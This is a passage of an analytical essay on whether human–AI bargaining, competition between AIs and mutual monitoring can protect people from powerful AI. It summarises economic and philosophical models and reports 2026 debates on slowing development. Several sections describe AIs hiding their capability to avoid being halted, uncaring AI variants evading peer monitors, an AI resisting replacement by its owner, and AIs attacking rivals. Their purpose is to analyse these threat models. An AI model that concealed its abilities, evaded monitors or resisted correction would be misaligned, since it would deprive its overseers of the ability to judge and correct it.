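In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans who get a share *x* receive a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises *s*, so humans can reach the same payoff with a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of them.

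With human cooperation, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*) towards its own goal, where κ is its capability. It gets this cooperation only if humans receive enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ, which measures its independence. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without humans, to 1, where losing their cooperation would not reduce its output.

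An AI that does not care about people compares what it can make alone, θκ, with what it can make alongside them, κ(1 − *x*). It gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if *x* is more than 1/*s*. Both can gain only if

θ < 1 − 1/*s*

If *s* is 10, exchange can keep humans at their old standard until the AI is 90 per cent independent, assuming a tenth of the resources is also enough to keep human work going.

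| Independence of the AI | Largest share it would give humans | Human payoff, as a percentage of the payoff before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 157 |
| 80% | 20% | 137 |
| 90% | 10% | 100 |
| 95% | 5% | 62 |
| 100% | nothing | 0 |

The condition no longer depends on how capable the AI is. Even a vastly capable AI has to give something in return for anything it cannot do without, while a mediocre one that needs nobody gives nothing. In the contest of strength between blocs, humans became irrelevant simply because the blocs grew, but in Mohseni's model they become irrelevant when AI can do without them, which could happen sooner or much later.

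An AI would also offer humans less than the largest share it would be willing to give them. Suppose humans keep working as long as they get at least 5 per cent of the resources. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer exactly 5 per cent, even if it depended on humans completely, provided they would be worse off if the talks broke down. That share would leave humans with 62 per cent of their old payoff.

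In Mohseni's main illustration, *s* is 3, so exchange could in principle work until the AI is 67 per cent independent. But the AI's bargaining power grows as it becomes more independent, and humans fall below their old standard when it is only about 34 per cent independent. He also tried 16,384 combinations of the model's numbers. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but when the AI didn't care about humans, bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not forecasts.

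### Several buyers, several sellers

Rivalry between AIs helps people most at this point. If two AIs bid to work with humanity and only one can win, each will raise its offer until winning is worth no more than losing. Humans then get the largest share in the table. With an AI that is 50 per cent independent, they get half of the resources, compared with the 5 per cent that a single AI with all the bargaining power would leave them. In Mohseni's main illustration, this competition would keep people above their old standard until AI was 67 per cent independent, instead of 34 per cent.

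But competition can only raise the AIs' offers for something they need. When they are 95 per cent independent of humans, even a hundred bidders would offer no more than 5 per cent. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or several AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, in which case they would not bid against each other.

Competition among humans weakens their bargaining position. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they sell. The kings of Asia Minor were in a similar position after 168 BC, when they competed to denounce one another to Rome, the only power left. To avoid this, two countries that could each supply the same chips would need to agree on a joint price, and each would be tempted to break the agreement.

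A group with something irreplaceable can do very well without anyone else benefiting. Mohseni models a case where 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that AI needs. This elite stays above its old standard until AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI does not care about anyone. Everyone else needs a caring AI much earlier to stay above theirs. He notes that this gap comes from assuming, plausibly, that ordinary people bargain less well and lose more from a breakdown. Even so, "humans have leverage" can mean that a few firms or governments have it.

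### When the need is gone

Once an AI needs nothing from people, their only leverage is the harm they could do to it. Mohseni measures this harm as the output the AI would lose if talks broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. A fully independent AI will leave humans at their old standard of living only if that fraction is larger than the share they need to maintain it. With *s* at 10, humans would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. Menelik's artillery gave Ethiopia leverage of this kind. Humans' power to do harm would have to grow as fast as the AI does, and Mohseni expects it to shrink in relative terms.

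Otherwise the AI has to care about people. Mohseni gives the human payoff a weight α in the AI's aims, and the AI's own goal a weight of 1 − α. If the AI is fully independent and *s* is 10, α has to be more than 0.61 when the AI's capability is 10, 0.94 when it is 100 and 0.99 when it is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units, so only the upward trend is meaningful. That trend depends on the AI having what he calls insatiable goals, meaning that its use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's. If its goal can be satisfied, a moderate amount of care may be enough.

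Much of this rests on Mohseni's stated assumptions that more capable AI will be more independent, bargain better and be harder to hurt, and that a breakdown will harm humans more. He names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for people keep appearing, that dependence might never end.

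The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI will be limited. Mohseni replies that this shows only that human work adds something, and that for people to keep their old standard of living, it has to add more than the share they need.

Very unequal partnerships do last in nature, such as the one between cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni says they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. But a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

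AI may also make the world so rich that keeping humans would take almost none of its resources. Mohseni answers that this gives an AI no reason to keep them if it gets nothing in return.

The strongest objection is that an AI with no need of humans could leave them alone, as people do with the mites in their eyelashes, to use Stephenson's comparison. Mohseni accepts that people lose nothing if the AI can get all it wants without touching what they have. So his result that exchange stops benefiting both sides doesn't show that people end up worse off than before AI. That would happen only if the AI also wanted the same land, energy and materials. It could then get them by outbidding people, without attacking anyone.

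### AIs that police each other

Rivalry could still protect people if AIs that cared about them kept watch on the rest. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If the caring variants leave 10 per cent of their resources to humans and the uncaring ones leave nothing, the uncaring ones spread faster unless they expect to lose at least 10 per cent in penalties.

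If the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as uncaring variants spread, because those variants do not report each other. Suppose monitors would catch 90 per cent of offenders if they all did their job, and each one caught loses half its resources. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.1/(0.9 × 0.5), or 78 per cent. Uncaring variants die out if they start below that share of the population and take over if they start above it. If monitors would catch only 30 per cent, the tipping point drops to 33 per cent. At 20 per cent, even a few uncaring variants will spread. More capable AIs are probably harder to catch, so a system that works at first could fail later without anyone changing it. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the population.

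Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, are more hopeful, arguing in a draft paper that a world with many superintelligences is probably safer than a world with one. If each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single superintelligence probably wouldn't share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. With 20 AIs, the chance that at least one shares human values is 88 per cent if their chances are independent. If all 20 were built by similar methods and succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 10 per cent.

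A friendly minority would also have to last. In another of Mohseni's results, several AIs give resources to humans, and each grows according to what it keeps. The generous ones fall behind, and a single AI with some resources and too little care for humans is enough to bring the human share down to the old standard or below it. But the generous AIs in this model can't punish or fight the others, so the result applies more to charity than to alliances.

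### Could humans hold the balance?

A balance between AIs can also fail at the start. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rivals, and a second AI, which starts later, prepares a defence. Only the first AI is left if preparing the attack takes less time than the second AI's delay and defence combined. For example, if the second AI starts 15 days late and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, it survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare but not one that takes 6.

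They provisionally expect attacks to be quicker than both defences and delays, partly because finding one hole in a computer system on a small budget is easier than closing them all. On these estimates, their model predicts a world with one AI, although they would prefer a world with many.

Humans could try to help whichever AI was behind, though unlike Britain they would be living among the powers they were trying to balance. They would also need very good information about each bloc's strength. If the blocs had strengths of 10 and 10.5, a small error could lead humans to add their strength of 1 to the stronger bloc. They would then help a combined force of 11.5 defeat the bloc they needed as a counterweight.

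Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives several reasons why it would be hard to tell who is ahead. The paper is about war between AIs and people, but most of its reasons also apply to comparing two AIs. A test score does not convert into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought such a war, and the weapons would be unfamiliar. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in new situations, and their abilities sometimes jump suddenly, so a good estimate could soon be out of date.

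The AIs would also have a motive to hide their strength. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to look weaker, even one that cares about people. The result holds if such AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough to be worth the risk of detection. A policy of helping the weaker AI would probably reward the same pretence, since the stronger AI would gain by seeming to need help.

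The rivals could also misjudge each other. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything they are fighting over. If each thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects to end up with 40 per cent of the original total, and both would prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to war. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 per cent, and no split can give both that much.

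### What the rivalry would cost

A war between AIs could be terrible for people who had no part in it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict, and say their preference for many AIs depends on such conflicts being rare. Goldstein explains why the usual limits on war might not hold. Armies spare each other's cities partly because both have cities to lose, but AIs may have no civilians of their own. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, and germ weapons would not hurt them. Human help could make matters worse if it only kept the losing AI going, as moderate outside support does in Levine and Modica's model.

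The race to build the systems carries risks before any of them fight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare it to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. They also argue that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, which they consider more dangerous.

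Competition can also spread safety practices. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is a company's account of its own influence, and it concerns practices that help attract staff. The same approach is much less likely to work for precautions that would cause a company to lose its lead.

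Rivalry also gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines. A company or army that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence over the main systems of society through ordinary incentives like these, without any hostile AI. Governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed human work and thought, and that reason would weaken as AI took over both.

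*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future and does not measure anything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted.

If the argument is right, though, relying on rivalry is partly self-defeating. Competing AIs may bid more for human help, but everyone who competes by using AI also gains by needing fewer people. In Mohseni's terms, competition raises the human share towards 1 − θ but probably also raises θ.

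### Other ways to be safe

The most direct alternative is AI that cares about people whether or not it needs them. Mohseni concludes that mutual need can give people time to develop such AI but cannot replace it. Bengio and colleagues explain that developing it is difficult because developers train AI to imitate people and reward it for results, and either method can produce a system that deceives people or tries to preserve itself.

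Humans could also insist on binding terms while they can still stop the move to independent AI. In Mohseni's model, they stop it whenever they expect a later bargain to be worse than the present one. When the AI did not care about humans, 65 per cent of the cases he computed ended in a halt that left both sides worse off than some deal they could have made. This is the weaker ally's commitment problem, and a promise that the AI could not break would solve it. But someone would have to enforce that promise against an AI that might later outwit them. Mohseni advises making such arrangements early, since their terms will reflect each side's bargaining power at the time.

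Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. They argue that under present law, when humans and AIs have conflicting goals, the best strategy for each side is to disable the other. For example, an owner would like to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals with one that shares 80 per cent, and the AI expects this and resists. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. They think a right not to be shut down would not be credible, and would help AIs only by making humans worse off.

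They argue that a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Trade is different because both sides gain from it. People could sell an AI computing time in return for a cancer cure, and keep making such deals for years. Suppose an AI could seize 60 by turning on people, but earns 10 a year by trading with them. If each year's earnings are worth 90 per cent of the previous year's, the trade is worth 100 in total, and the AI does better by trading. If the yearly earnings fall to 5, the trade is worth only 50, and the AI does better by attacking.

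Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value for longer than many people think, even after AI is better at every task. They accept that the most capable AIs "may simply not need anything from humans." Their proposal would therefore work best when humans were already fairly safe. It could also help rival AIs make reliable deals, though probably only small ones, since no court could enforce an agreement to remove humanity.

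A single overseer, whether an AI or an institution, could stop the race and keep the peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that gambling once on a single AI might be safer than living through endless wars between many AIs. But the people under an overseer would have no rival power to turn to and would depend entirely on its intentions. If the overseer were a human institution that controlled the world's computing, it would resemble the elite in Mohseni's example.

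Bengio and colleagues doubt that any bargain with AIs much stronger than humans would last. They point out that two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, and that weaker groups have generally fared badly without such a balance. They propose holding off on superintelligent AIs that pursue goals until someone knows how to make them safe, and building "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. It could also check the plans of AIs that do act. They admit that somebody could make it act as an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, so laws and security would still have to prevent that.

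### Slowing down in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were openly discussing a slower pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slowing down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and he wanted governments and industry in democratic countries to manage the pace together. He also wanted the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports to stay ahead.

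Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reported that Altman also hoped to coordinate with other companies, but that competition law might be an obstacle. An agreement to hold back better products can look much like a cartel to a regulator. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described three proposals that Altman had presented to his staff, and predicted that getting every leading developer to agree on one would be hard.

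Governments had gone less far. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence backed evaluators inside companies. These measures would help people find out what rival systems were doing, but neither limits how fast anyone builds AI.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws including a speed limit on AI improving itself. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

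Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. His group's forecasters estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI by two or three days.
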